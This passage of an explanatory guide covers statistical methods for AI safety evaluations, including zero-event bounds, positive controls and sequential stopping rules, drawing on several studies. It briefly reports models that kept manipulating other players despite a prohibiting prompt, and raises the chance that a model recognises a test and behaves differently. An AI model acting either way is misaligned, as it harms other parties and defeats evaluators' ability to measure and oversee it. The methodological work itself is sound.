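Kaur's second result concerns the choice of test. She replaces the two harm rates with the probabilities that a testing procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptably safe one. In her example, a skilled tester's campaign would succeed 90% of the time against the unsafe model and 10% of the time against the acceptably safe one. If one such campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptably safe. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

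The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on the campaign's success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones. If it would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 85% against a safe one, five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure of the better procedure. A whole campaign counts as a single trial, even if the tester sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

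The researcher can use this idea on a small scale. Suppose she finds false statements on which the model would give in 60% of the time if her hypothesis is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. For ordinary statements, the rates are 30% and 10%. If the model never gives in, seven trials with the first kind of statement would be slightly stronger evidence against her hypothesis than 20 trials with ordinary ones. Her conclusion would then apply only to the first kind.

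Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a company's research arm, but readers can check her mathematics themselves. She calls it elementary, and a calculator is enough to confirm that (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ is 0.77. Her inputs are less certain because she based the assumed harm rates on sparse published estimates and chose the 90% and 10% for illustration. To measure the 90% figure, a tester needs a model already known to have the capability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a measurement.

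A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. If users send different ones, they may see the behaviour more often than the bound. When Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising, because the test prompts were written to provoke harm. Kaur had no large sample of real attacks to compare them with.

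### A declaration of safety after 0 of 20

Researchers can also decide before a run how high the bound may be. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method for detecting faults in a simulated decision-making system with 24 components. They counted a false alarm when the method consistently signalled a fault in a component that had none. Before the run, they required the one-sided 95% bound on the false-alarm rate to be at most 20%. The method raised no false alarms in the 20 components it could assess, which gave a bound of 13.9%, and the protocol returned the verdict "SAFETY CONFIRMED".

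Zhu and Chang were careful in choosing 20 as the sample size. The experiment contained more than three million simulated episodes, but they do not count these as independent. They also found no false alarms in 54 combinations of component and demand level, which would give an upper bound of 5.4% on the false-alarm rate. They report that figure only as a description, because several combinations share a component.

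The verdict concerns false alarms by the detection method and is much narrower than it sounds. Zhu and Chang state that it does not mean the method has no false positives or a false alarm rate of 5%. It also does not cover new kinds of component or fault-free data from changed conditions. Zhu and Chang chose the 20% tolerance for this experiment and do not offer it as a general standard. The bound excludes four components that had too little data to assess.

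With 20 components, the rule allowed no false alarms, because even one would have raised the bound to about 22%. A method with an actual false alarm rate of 20% would pass only about 1% of the time, so the test is strict about the rate it was designed to exclude. But a method with an actual rate of 10% would pass 12% of the time, so "false alarm rate below 20%" would have been a better verdict.

### Zeros without a denominator

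A reader can calculate a bound only if the report gives the number of trials. For *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for zero or near-zero results in documents from eight AI developers and selected one claim from each where possible. Three of the claims gave the number of trials, and the last column shows their bounds, calculated with the formula for independent trials.

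| Model | Reported result | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one task | 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 challenges solved, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges solved, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

These bounds are not directly comparable because the first limits the success rate per attempt at a single task, while the other two limit the share of similar challenges that the model would solve at least once. The latter two hold only if the developers' challenges are a fair sample of that wider set. Singh likewise warns against treating task counts and attempt counts as interchangeable.

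The claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft reported a 0% defect rate on self-harm for its Phi-4-Mini model. The upper bound on the true rate is 14% if that result came from 20 trials and 0.1% if it came from 3,000. Without a stated rounding rule, a reader can't be sure that the count was zero. The search found no qualifying document for Mistral, the eighth developer.

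The review cannot show how common this practice is, because Singh gave priority to the earliest document with a count and a zero or near-zero result, and a developer that left the denominator out of one claim may report it elsewhere. In a preliminary review of nine documents published by AI developers, Kaur similarly found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the responses were correlated.

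### Clustered prompts

The zero-event bound assumes independent trials, so it is too low when responses to the same statement are positively correlated. Suppose the behaviour never appears in the earlier design, which has eight false statements, five responses to each and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5. A beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 16%, more than twice the 7% for independent trials. A rougher method, which puts the effective sample size of 13 into the simple formula, gives about 20%. Kaur recommends reporting the beta-binomial bound beside the ordinary one.

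The bound rises because correlated occurrences cluster in a few prompts, which a small set can easily miss. The likelihood ratio weakens for the same reason. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1, a clean result would be about six times as probable at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, compared with 14 times for independent prompts.

When the behaviour never appears, the researcher also can't estimate the correlation, because every response is the same. She has to take it from a pilot or a similar behaviour, or report the bound for several possible values. If the correlation is 1, the worst case, she has only eight independent trials and a bound of 31%, just too high to exclude the 30% rate. Using 40 different statements would bring the bound back to 7%.

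## How can a failed measurement be told apart from an absent effect?

Every interval and bound so far is valid only if the experiment records the behaviour when it happens. If a bug in the researcher's scoring program marks every response as "no", she will see no occurrences in 40 trials of each prompt. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −9 to +9 percentage points, and an equivalence test rules out a rise of 20 points. With 400 trials per prompt the interval would be narrower, but she would still learn nothing about the model.

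In this extreme case, she has reason to suspect a failure from the old prompt's results. Its long-run rate is 10%, and 40 trials at that rate would show no occurrences only about 1.5% of the time. Partial failures are harder to notice, because a scorer that misses half the cases would find about two occurrences under the old prompt instead of four, which could easily look like chance.

*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion using audio and physiological recordings, warns that a failed measurement and an absent effect "produce the same number". A researcher therefore needs evidence, separate from the main result, that the experiment could have detected the effect.

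### Five ways to miss a real effect

| What can go wrong | Check to register | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt did not change what it was meant to change | Manipulation check | If the new prompt should make the user seem more expert, ask the model in separate trials how expert the user is |
| The model lacks an ability that the task presupposes | Competence gate | Ask the model, without any pressure, whether each statement is true |
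| The scorer misses the behaviour | Audit on planted cases | Mix in responses written to agree with a false statement, and count how many the scorer catches |
| The rate is stuck at its floor or ceiling | Pilot rate inside a usable range | Run the old prompt first and require a rate that leaves room for a 20-point rise |
| The model recognises the test and behaves differently | Positive control in the same format | Include a prompt that produces the behaviour in ordinary use |

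Each check needs a threshold and a consequence. If a check fails, the run is not evidence for or against the hypothesis it was meant to test, so it can't support a null finding, however narrow the interval. The researcher may still stop work, for example because no model she can afford passes the competence gate, but she has learned nothing about the effect.

### Did the prompt change anything?

The simplest manipulation check is to confirm that the changed text reached the model. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) tested whether adding context to a transcription tool's prompt, such as names and special vocabulary, changed its error rate. It included a software audit to establish that the context had reached the model. A template that silently dropped the context would also have produced a null result.

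A prompt can also reach the model without changing what it was meant to change. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) predicted that a prompt prohibiting manipulation would keep the rate of manipulation below 5% in every model. The prediction failed on several tasks, and the paper concluded that the prohibition had changed the wording of the model's role but not the role itself. In one game, the model still benefited from exploiting the other players. This explanation is plausible, but the paper proposed it after seeing the prediction fail.

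A registered check failed in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026). In a series of experiments covering 16 languages, Fukui put groups of ten simulated agents through a scenario of escalating coercion. Some agents received a prompt prefix telling them to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. With Llama 3.3 70B, the prefix lowered an index of group "pathology" in English but raised it in Japanese. Fukui then tried GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen3 model in the same two languages, with 80 runs in all.

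The prefix had to raise the amount of protective language by more than 20%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 both met this criterion in a pilot with three runs per condition, but in the main experiment both failed it in Japanese and in English. The ratios in Japanese and English were 0.74 and 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.99 and 1.17 for Qwen3. Llama's had earlier been 1.63 and 2.41. Three runs give a noisy estimate, and Fukui had already replaced one Qwen model that failed the criterion, so the replacement may have passed partly by luck.

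He kept all the data and treated the failure "as a finding" that different models respond to the same prefix in different ways. He also concedes that the prefix may not have influenced these two models at all. GPT-4o-mini's pathology index fell significantly in English, so the prefix probably changed something there, though not the amount of protective language.

The Japanese result is weaker. Neither model showed a significant change, and Fukui concludes that the harmful reversal is specific to Llama. But the runs behind this claim of absence failed their manipulation check, and the interval for Qwen3 extends to an increase of 0.68 standard deviations, which is not small.

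In another experiment, Fukui told Llama agents to address individuals by name, expecting this to reduce the pathology. In Japanese, the ratio of group words to references to individuals fell from about 310:1 to 43:1, which showed that the agents had followed the instruction, but the index did not fall. Unlike the void runs, this result is evidence against the instruction, because the check succeeded. However, about 86% of the agents' protective remarks still appealed to group harmony, compared with 89% in his first study. A check on that share would have shown that the instruction had changed the agents' vocabulary much more than their approach.

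### Can the model do the task?

If the model does not know that a statement is false, its agreement is a mistake and not a concession to the user. *Before the Choice*, the probe study that closed its main hypothesis as "NOT MET", addressed the equivalent problem by first requiring the model to show that it could choose correctly between routes, which were the options in that study.

The first candidate, Qwen3-4B, made the right choice in 9 of 16 cases, or 56%, below the registered minimum of 70%. Under the stopping rule, the author ran no probe study on it. Two larger models then scored 55% and 61%, while Gemma 4 31B got all 40 cases right and went on to further checks. A null result from any of the other three models would have been hard to interpret because their accuracy was close to chance.

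This 16-trial gate is itself a small experiment. A model that guesses between two options would pass it about 4% of the time, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% would fail it about 20% of the time. Wrongly rejecting a model matters little if another is available, but a researcher who cares about one particular model should use more trials.

### Can the rate move, and can the scorer see it?

If the researcher's false statements are so obvious that the model rejects them all under either prompt, she will get a null result whatever the new prompt does. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends a "severity ladder", a series of test items from mild to severe that includes some for which the behaviour occurs about half the time. If the behaviour jumps from never occurring to always occurring, the paper recommends switching to a manipulation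 that varies by degrees and to a continuous measure.

The scorer matters even when the rate can move. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, and c its specificity, the share of other responses it correctly leaves alone. If both are the same in each arm, then on average

recorded difference = (s + c − 1) × true difference

A scorer that catches half the cases and raises no false alarms makes a real rise from 10% to 30% look like a rise from 5% to 15%. With 40 trials per arm, the researcher would wrongly report a null finding in about 41% of experiments, compared with 5% with a perfect scorer.

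Overall agreement with human labels is a poor test of a scorer when the behaviour is rare. If 10% of responses show the behaviour, a scorer that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. The experimenter should therefore plant responses that clearly show the behaviour. If the scorer detects all 20 of 20 planted responses, its sensitivity on cases like these is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The experimenter also needs to plant responses without the behaviour to measure specificity.

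For one task, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* registered a requirement that an automatic classifier agree with the reference labels on at least 85% of samples. The classifier agreed on 20 of 26, or 77%. The 95% interval runs from about 58% to 89%, so its true agreement rate may have been high enough, but the researchers had not shown that it was, as the registered rule required.

### How strong a positive control should be

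A positive control tests the whole experiment at once by running it in a condition where the effect is already known to exist. Without one, researchers can only rule out particular faults. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports a randomised study of whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it. After a null result on the main hypothesis, the researchers ruled out two faults in their outcome measure. They acknowledge that they neither registered nor ran a positive control, so they cannot say how small an effect their method would have detected.

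A positive control is most informative when its effect is about as hard to detect as the smallest effect of interest. If the control prompt makes the model agree 90% of the time, a scorer that misses half the cases will still record 45%, and the control will pass. A control prompt with a true rate of 30% is a more demanding test. But with 40 trials per arm, a sound experiment would detect the difference between 30% and a 10% baseline only 63% of the time, so the researcher would void more than a third of her good runs. Reducing that share to 5% would require about 101 trials per arm. It takes less work to use a strong control prompt and check the scorer separately on planted cases.

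Passing controls also don't make up for a small sample. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, the controls passed for individual participants and the analysis returned a clean null. The researchers found that this analysis was uninformative for any plausible effect only when they calculated the power available from 30 trials per person, so the null couldn't show that an effect was absent.

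As a further check, they removed artefacts from the recordings. This made a known effect easier to detect, but the effect of interest did not grow. Our researcher could easily do something similar by switching to a more sensitive scorer and seeing whether the recorded difference between her prompts increases.

A control that worked in one set-up may fail in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of whether features inside small language models affect their output. In two set-ups with a 410-million-parameter model, removing directions that should have mattered often had the wrong effect, so those controls could not validate the test. In two set-ups with a 160-million-parameter model, the test detected 90% of such directions. A failed test is therefore informative only in the smaller model. Even there, the researchers warn that a feature that fails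 one kind of intervention may still matter, because some features showed an effect only when switched on where they are normally inactive.

The control must look like the test if it is to show whether the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. The old prompt can serve as the control if its 10% rate comes from ordinary use. A much lower rate in the experiment would then suggest that something about the format suppresses the behaviour. A prompt that orders the model to agree would not help, because a model that recognises a test can still follow orders. This check is the weakest of the five, since the model could treat the old prompt as ordinary and still recognise the new one as a test.

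### A null on quantization and welfare-related behaviour

In August 2026, an independent researcher preregistered a study of whether quantization changes behaviour that might bear on a model's welfare. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The primary endpoint was how often the model Qwen3-4B used a tool to leave a conversation out of refusal or aversion. With 154 scenarios and ten responses to each, the study could detect a shift of about 13 percentage points with 80% power.

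The plan compared the original 16-bit model with 8-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit versions. It excluded any version that was too incoherent, because a scorer might mistake garbled text for distress. The 3-bit version was far too incoherent. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 511, compared with 18 for the original, and about a third of its responses were invalid. The exit rate fell by 1.1 points at 8 bits and 0.4 points at 4 bits, but neither change was significant.

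The positive control was a second model, SmolLM3, which the author chose because earlier work had found that quantization raised the rate of successful attacks on it from 34.5% to 44.1%. That work used a different quantization method and measured a different outcome, so the author treated the control as weak in the preregistration. A change in SmolLM3's exit rate would be evidence that the experiment could detect an effect, but an unchanged rate would be uninformative.

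The null surprised the author, who then ran an altered form of the control. At first the validity screen rejected every version of SmolLM3, including the original, because a bug made it count sensible repeated answers to a repeated complaint as a loop. After the author fixed the bug, the study's own 4-bit method raised the control's exit rate by 6.1 points (p = 0.0004). The type of method for which others had found the fragility did not change the rate significantly.

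The control had passed under the registered rule. The author still amended the plan, reasoning that quantization cannot validate the experiment when its true effect on these outcomes is unknown. The new checks used cases with known answers. A judge model ranked constructed transcripts correctly by frustration, but gave all of them the top score for stable tone, even those in which the tone collapsed completely. Gemma 3 12B, which has a documented tendency toward emotional instability, scored 6.75 out of 10 for frustration, compared with 1.20 for Qwen3-4B.

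The amendment was good, but these checks validate the frustration scores, not the exit rate. The only evidence that the primary endpoint is sensitive is still the 6-point rise in a different model. The checks were also run after the null result, and the author admits that the project's records cannot prove that the threshold for the Gemma check was set before its result.

The average exit rate also hid changes in both directions. At 4 bits, 32% of scenarios switched between mostly leaving and mostly staying, compared with about 13% expected by chance. The null result therefore applies only to the average rate, and it would be wrong to report that quantization left exit behaviour unchanged.

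Qwen3-4B had also scored close to the floor on the secondary measure, frustration, with a score of exactly zero in 75.5% of the original model's responses. For the next study, the author wrote conversations that were more provoking and set five targets for the spread of scores before the first pilot. All tuning used the original model, so the author could not steer it towards an effect of quantization. The first pilot missed two targets, but the second met all five, with 27% of scores at zero.

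### A failed replication of introspection

Anthropic found that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could sometimes detect a concept that the experimenter had injected into their internal activations. At the best settings, the models immediately reported the injection, named the concept and remained coherent in about 20% of trials. An independent researcher tried to replicate this on Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection.

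Treating the 400 trials as one sample would give a misleadingly low upper bound of 0.7% on the success rate. The trials covered 20 combinations of concept, injection strength and prompt, and the original effect was strongest at particular settings. Each combination had 20 trials, which gives an upper bound of 14%. If one combination had matched the best settings for Opus, with a 20% success rate, the replication would have missed the effect only about 1% of the time.

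The injection clearly affected Llama. Strong injections made it name the concept in the middle of gibberish, while weak ones left its text coherent but the concept did not appear. A finer search between those strengths and a search over other layers of the network both found no success.

The replication didn't run a model known to succeed through the same code, so it had no positive control. The 80 trials without an injection show only that the set-up doesn't produce false positives. The author also lists several possible faults, including a compressed 8-bit copy of the model, different injection software and the choice of only two concepts. Until these are ruled out, the result shows only that this copy of Llama failed with these two concepts and this code. It doesn't support the author's claim to have falsified the idea that introspection is a general property of large trained models.

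### Could the probe have read the information?

*Before the Choice* went further in separating a failed measurement from an absent effect. Its first probe, which had to identify a state on the route not chosen, got 2.0% of pairs right, while a simple baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. The paper kept the "NOT MET" verdict and used separate development data to test whether the probe could read anything simpler. The probe could not reliably identify even labels that appeared in the prompt, so its failure was weak evidence about what the model represented.

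The author then redesigned both the task and the probe, and registered a positive control that required the probe to identify a state on the chosen route, from 12 candidates, with at least 80% accuracy. The probe reached only 39.9%, so the author classed the null result on the unchosen route as inconclusive.

For the next attempt, the author added training data and chose which layer of the model to read using only performance on the control, because choosing the layer that best revealed the unchosen route would have favoured the hypothesis. On new data, accuracy was 88.6% on the control, 75.6% on a second control (identifying how the chosen route continued), and 52.1% on the unchosen route, where chance is 50% (p = 0.18).

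This second null is much more informative than the first. The 95% interval runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, so a probe that can read the chosen route can read the unchosen one only slightly, if at all, under these conditions. The author still calls the result exploratory and does not claim that the information is absent from the model. A further test with about 600 groups of items would have had only about 35% power to detect a true advantage of two points, so the author did not run it.

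### Can these checks excuse any null?

A sceptic could object that a researcher determined to explain away a null result will always find another failed check. Fukui turned a failed check into a finding, and in the quantization study, doubts about the experiment's sensitivity arose after an unexpected null. Researchers who look for faults only when they dislike a result don't scrutinize their positive results as closely.

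The objection holds for checks that depend on the main result. If our researcher declares her 20-trial screen faulty whenever it misses the success threshold, and repeats it up to twice, a useless prompt will succeed about 12% of the time instead of 4%. If she repeats the screen only when the scorer fails its audit on planted cases, whatever the success count, a useless prompt still has a 4% chance of succeeding in the run she accepts.

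She should therefore set each check, its threshold and the consequence of failing it before the run, and look at the checks before the main result. If a check fails, she must treat a positive result as void, just as she would a null. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* applies its warning about the missing positive control to its one positive result too. She should also limit repairs, for example to one repeat, and if the checks still fail, stop and report that she could not test the hypothesis. If the checks pass and the sample is large enough, she must count a null result against her hypothesis.

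Every extra check can also fail by chance. Five independent checks that each reject a sound experiment 5% of the time would together reject about 23% of sound experiments. It is better to register a few checks with large samples, starting with the scorer audit, which needs no new responses from the model under study.

A researcher may discover a fault she did not foresee. She should report it, and she may have to withdraw a null finding. The fault does not turn the result into support for her hypothesis, and any repaired experiment needs fresh data and its own preregistration.

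## May a run be stopped early or extended?

Suppose the behaviour appears in three of the researcher's 20 trials, which is an undecided result. She could easily run another 20, which would narrow her interval. The danger is that she adds them because of this result, then applies a test that assumes she fixed the number of trials in advance.

### Why repeated looks raise false positives

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive if a researcher runs it once. If she tests after 20 trials, adds 20, tests all 40 and carries on until something is significant, each test, or look, raises the overall chance of a false positive. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated that chance for two equally good treatments compared at the 5% level at equally spaced looks. It is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. The figure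 for five looks is lower than the 23% for five separate experiments because successive looks share most of their data. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is eventually certain.

In the running example, five in 20 and eight in 40 are each significant at the 5% level. If the prompt does nothing and she tests at both points, she will claim an effect 6.7% of the time.

*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard adding data after checking for significance as legitimate, because a larger sample has more power. Checking results partway through was also common in medicine. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that investigators had analysed results before the end in 33 of them. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

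### Stopping only for lack of promise

A rule that can stop a run early only by declaring it a failure can't create false positives. It removes some, because a few of the runs it stops would have recovered and reached significance by chance. It also removes some true positives for the same reason.

If a researcher plans 40 trials and will claim success at eight or more occurrences, her false positive rate is 4.2% and her power to detect a true rate of 30% is 94%. If she also stops after 20 trials when she has seen two or fewer occurrences, those figures fall to 3.8% and 93%, and the average number of trials spent on a useless prompt drops from 40 to 26. That saving is worth the small loss of power. If she instead stops at four or fewer, power drops to 75%. *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* describes the same trade-off in medicine, where stopping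 for lack of promise is called stopping for futility. Strict rules can greatly reduce power, while lenient ones seldom stop a trial of a useless treatment.

A researcher can stop a run early without changing either error rate if the run can no longer reach the required number of occurrences. For example, if she needs five occurrences in 20 trials and has none after 16, the four remaining trials can't get her to five.

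A futility stop, like any other kill, is not by itself a null finding. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* points out that such a stop may reflect an inadequate design rather than an ineffective treatment.

### Simon's two-stage design

Cancer researchers commonly use Richard Simon's 1989 design for single-arm trials with a yes-or-no outcome. Four numbers define it, as *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis* explains. The investigators treat n₁ patients and stop if r₁ or fewer respond. Otherwise they continue to n patients in all, and they claim success only if more than r respond. They can't claim success after the first stage, however good the results are.

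For rates of 10% and 30%, one such design starts with ten trials. The researcher stops if the behaviour appears at most once. Otherwise, they run 19 more trials and claim success if it appears in at least six of the 29. This gives a 4.7% false positive rate and 81% power. Testing a useless prompt takes 15 trials on average, compared with 25 for a single-stage screen with a false positive rate of at most 5% and power of at least 80%.

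The saving comes from a strict first stage. When the true rate is 30%, the design stops after ten trials about 15% of the time, and these early stops account for most of its false kills. In *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs*, Kim and Schell (2019) criticise Simon's "optimal" version, which minimises the average sample size for a useless treatment, for this problem and propose modified designs.

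The final threshold also depends on her obeying the first-stage rule. If she always ran all 29 trials and kept the threshold of six, the false positive rate would be 6.4%. A futility rule that has to be obeyed in this way is called "binding". *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline for trials that change as they go, advises researchers to state whether their rules are binding and notes that experts often recommend non-binding ones.

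### Extending the 20-trial screen

The researcher's screen has a success threshold of five and a kill threshold of two. She can turn it into a two-stage design by running exactly 20 more trials if she sees three or four occurrences. She also needs a threshold for the combined count out of 40.

| Combined success threshold | False success (true rate 10%) | Success (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 6.3% | 93% |
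| 9 or more | 4.9% | 90% |
| 10 or more | 4.5% | 87% |

Eight would be the right threshold for a single run of 40, but she has already had one chance to succeed, so she needs nine.

If she killed the idea at every combined count below nine, she would miss a real 30% effect almost 10% of the time, twice her limit. She can instead kill it at six or fewer and leave seven and eight undecided, without extending the run again.

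| True rate | Kill | Undecided | Success | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 26 |
| 20% | 34% | 17% | 49% | 28 |
| 30% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 24 |

Both error rates are now just below 5%, and the chance of an undecided result at a true rate of 30% has fallen from 20% to 5%. The first-stage kill rule is non-binding, meaning that her false success rate would stay just under 5% even if she ignored the rule and always ran the second batch.

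The calculation assumes that the second batch has the same rate as the first, so she needs new false statements of the same kind and has to keep the model version and prompt wording unchanged.

### Group-sequential boundaries

A researcher who wants to look at the data more than twice can use a group-sequential design, which sets a stricter significance level at each look so that the overall false positive rate stays at 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the levels for five looks under three well-known rules.

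| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Pocock's rule makes it easiest to stop early, but it requires stronger evidence at the final look. In his example, a lymphoma trial with five planned looks, 31 of 59 patients responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other at the final look. An ordinary test gives a p-value just under 0.05, but the rule required 0.0158, so Pocock calls the result "interesting but inconclusive". The O'Brien–Fleming rule mostly avoids this problem because it uses very little of the 5% false-positive allowance before the last look. With three looks and 90% power, Pocock's rule needs a maximum sample about 15% larger than a fixed design, while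 O'Brien–Fleming needs one less than 2% larger.

These rules control false positives but leave the estimates biased. A run that stops early for success has usually been helped by chance. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The average estimate among the significant trials was 0.53.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply Pocock's rule to AI model benchmarks, checking the results after every 100 examples. Their test assumes independent observations and a roughly normal distribution. Exact binomial calculations like those above are safer with batches of 20 and a rate near 10%.

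### Conditional power

A researcher can also decide at each look whether to stop by calculating conditional power, the probability that the run will reach its final threshold, given the results so far and an assumed true rate for the remaining trials. Law, Grayling and Mander (2020), in *A stochastically curtailed two-arm randomised phase II trial design for binary outcomes*, stop for failure when conditional power falls below one fixed limit and for success when it rises above another. They calculate the error rates exactly, taking the early stops into account.

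Suppose she plans 40 trials, counts eight or more occurrences as success, and has seen two in the first 20. She needs six more in the remaining 20. Conditional power is 58% if the true rate is 30%, but about 1% if she assumes the 10% rate observed so far. Using the observed rate would make almost any slow start look hopeless, so she has to state which rate she assumes. Law and colleagues use the rates from the original plan.

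They use conditional power because a fixed first-stage threshold can end a trial that still has a good chance of succeeding. They mention a study with a Simon design whose stopping boundary included a point where an effective treatment still had a 0.8 probability of success. However, conditional power calculated at the planned rate can make a failing idea look more promising than it is. Even with no occurrences in 20 trials, it is 23%, although a 30% rate would almost never produce such a start. Conditional power can help save money by showing whether the run could still succeed, but the interval is the better guide to whether the effect exists.

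### E-values, which allow any stopping time

Unlike all the methods so far, an e-value does not need a plan for when to look at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis of no effect, in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true.

The researcher starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the rate is 30% instead of 10%. She multiplies her money by 0.30/0.10, or 3, whenever the behaviour appears, and by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, whenever it doesn't. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.70/0.90), which is 1, so she can't expect to gain. The probability that her money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every trial and claim success as soon as she has 20 units, with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

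She has 1.5 units after four occurrences in 20 trials, or 0.4 after three. Either way, she can stop or run five or fifty more trials without having planned to. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, uses e-values for this reason and lists "the budget ran out" among the stopping rules that remain valid.

Being able to stop a run early or extend it reduces power. Six occurrences in 20 trials give 22 units, but five give only 5.6, which is not enough at that point even though five would have passed the ordinary test.

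| Plan | Maximum trials | Average trials at 10% | False success at 10% | Power at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen of 20 | 20 | 20 | 4% | 76% |
| Simon's design, 10 then 19 | 29 | 15 | 5% | 81% |
| 20, then 20 more if undecided | 40 | 26 | 5% | 90% |
| 40, with a futility stop after 20 | 40 | 26 | 4% | 93% |
| E-value, checked after every trial | 40 | 39 | 3% | 87% |

For a study this small, a planned second batch is the better choice if she can keep to it. The e-value suits a researcher who knows she will check the results constantly or does not know how many trials she can run. She can also stop at any time if the results look unpromising, which would bring the average below 39 trials. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, try to reduce the loss of power. At each step they calculate how likely the planned fixed-size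 test is to reject if the remaining data follow the hypothesis of no effect, and they stop when that probability is high enough.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values for audits in which the tester chooses each case based on earlier results. Some of these audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. They test whether a model falls below a performance target on some group of inputs, and can't measure its average rate because the tester picks cases for their difficulty.

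E-values do not correct other faults in an experiment. The researcher still has to choose each bet before she sees the trial it applies to. If she sends the same false statement five times, the later bets are no longer fair, because the first response helps predict the others.

### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Many Bayesians hold that these corrections are unnecessary. If the true rate is p, the probability of a particular sequence with k occurrences in n trials is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The rule for when to stop does not change how this probability depends on p. The researcher's posterior, which is her updated belief about the rate, is therefore the same whether she planned n trials or stopped because she liked the result. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if researchers judge the evidence by the Bayes factor.

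The stopping rule can still change how often she is misled. The imaginary money in the betting example is also the Bayes factor for a 30% rate over a 10% rate. Suppose the prompt does nothing, and she stops and claims moderate evidence when the Bayes factor reaches 3. If she looks only once, after 20 trials, she makes that claim 4% of the time. If she looks after every trial, she makes it within 20 trials 23% of the time, partly because an occurrence on the first trial is enough.

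A Bayesian can answer that real effects also reach a Bayes factor of 3 more often. If half of the researcher's prompts raise the rate to 30% and the rest do nothing, about 80% of the runs that stop this way have found a real effect. Her stated confidence is therefore justified, since a Bayes factor of 3 and even prior odds imply a probability of at least 75%. But if only one prompt in ten works, about 30% of the runs that stop this way have found a real effect, and a researcher who still assumed even odds would be badly overconfident.

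*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that posterior odds may become inaccurate under optional stopping when researchers use a default prior they do not really believe, as they often do. Simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder had shown that the odds remain accurate, but he drew the true effects from the same prior that he used in the analysis. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping, and concludes that their performance in practice depends on the model, the prior and the purpose of the analysis.

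The Bayesian argument about the posterior is correct, but it does not cover how often a useless prompt would have produced such a report. Readers of many small studies want to know this because they do not know how many of the researcher's prompts work. The researcher should therefore state her stopping rule even if her own analysis does not need it.

### Stopping at a precision instead of a verdict

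A researcher can also stop a run when her estimate is precise enough, whatever the estimate is, rather than when the data favour a particular answer. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute presented optstop, a free Python package that applies this rule to evaluations of language models.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program that updates a Bayesian model during the run and checks the width of a 97% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 97% probability, given the model). By default it stops when the interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. It applies this rule to each test item, which it may ask several times, and to the whole task. If the interval almost stops shrinking before it reaches the target width, a fallback rule can end the run.

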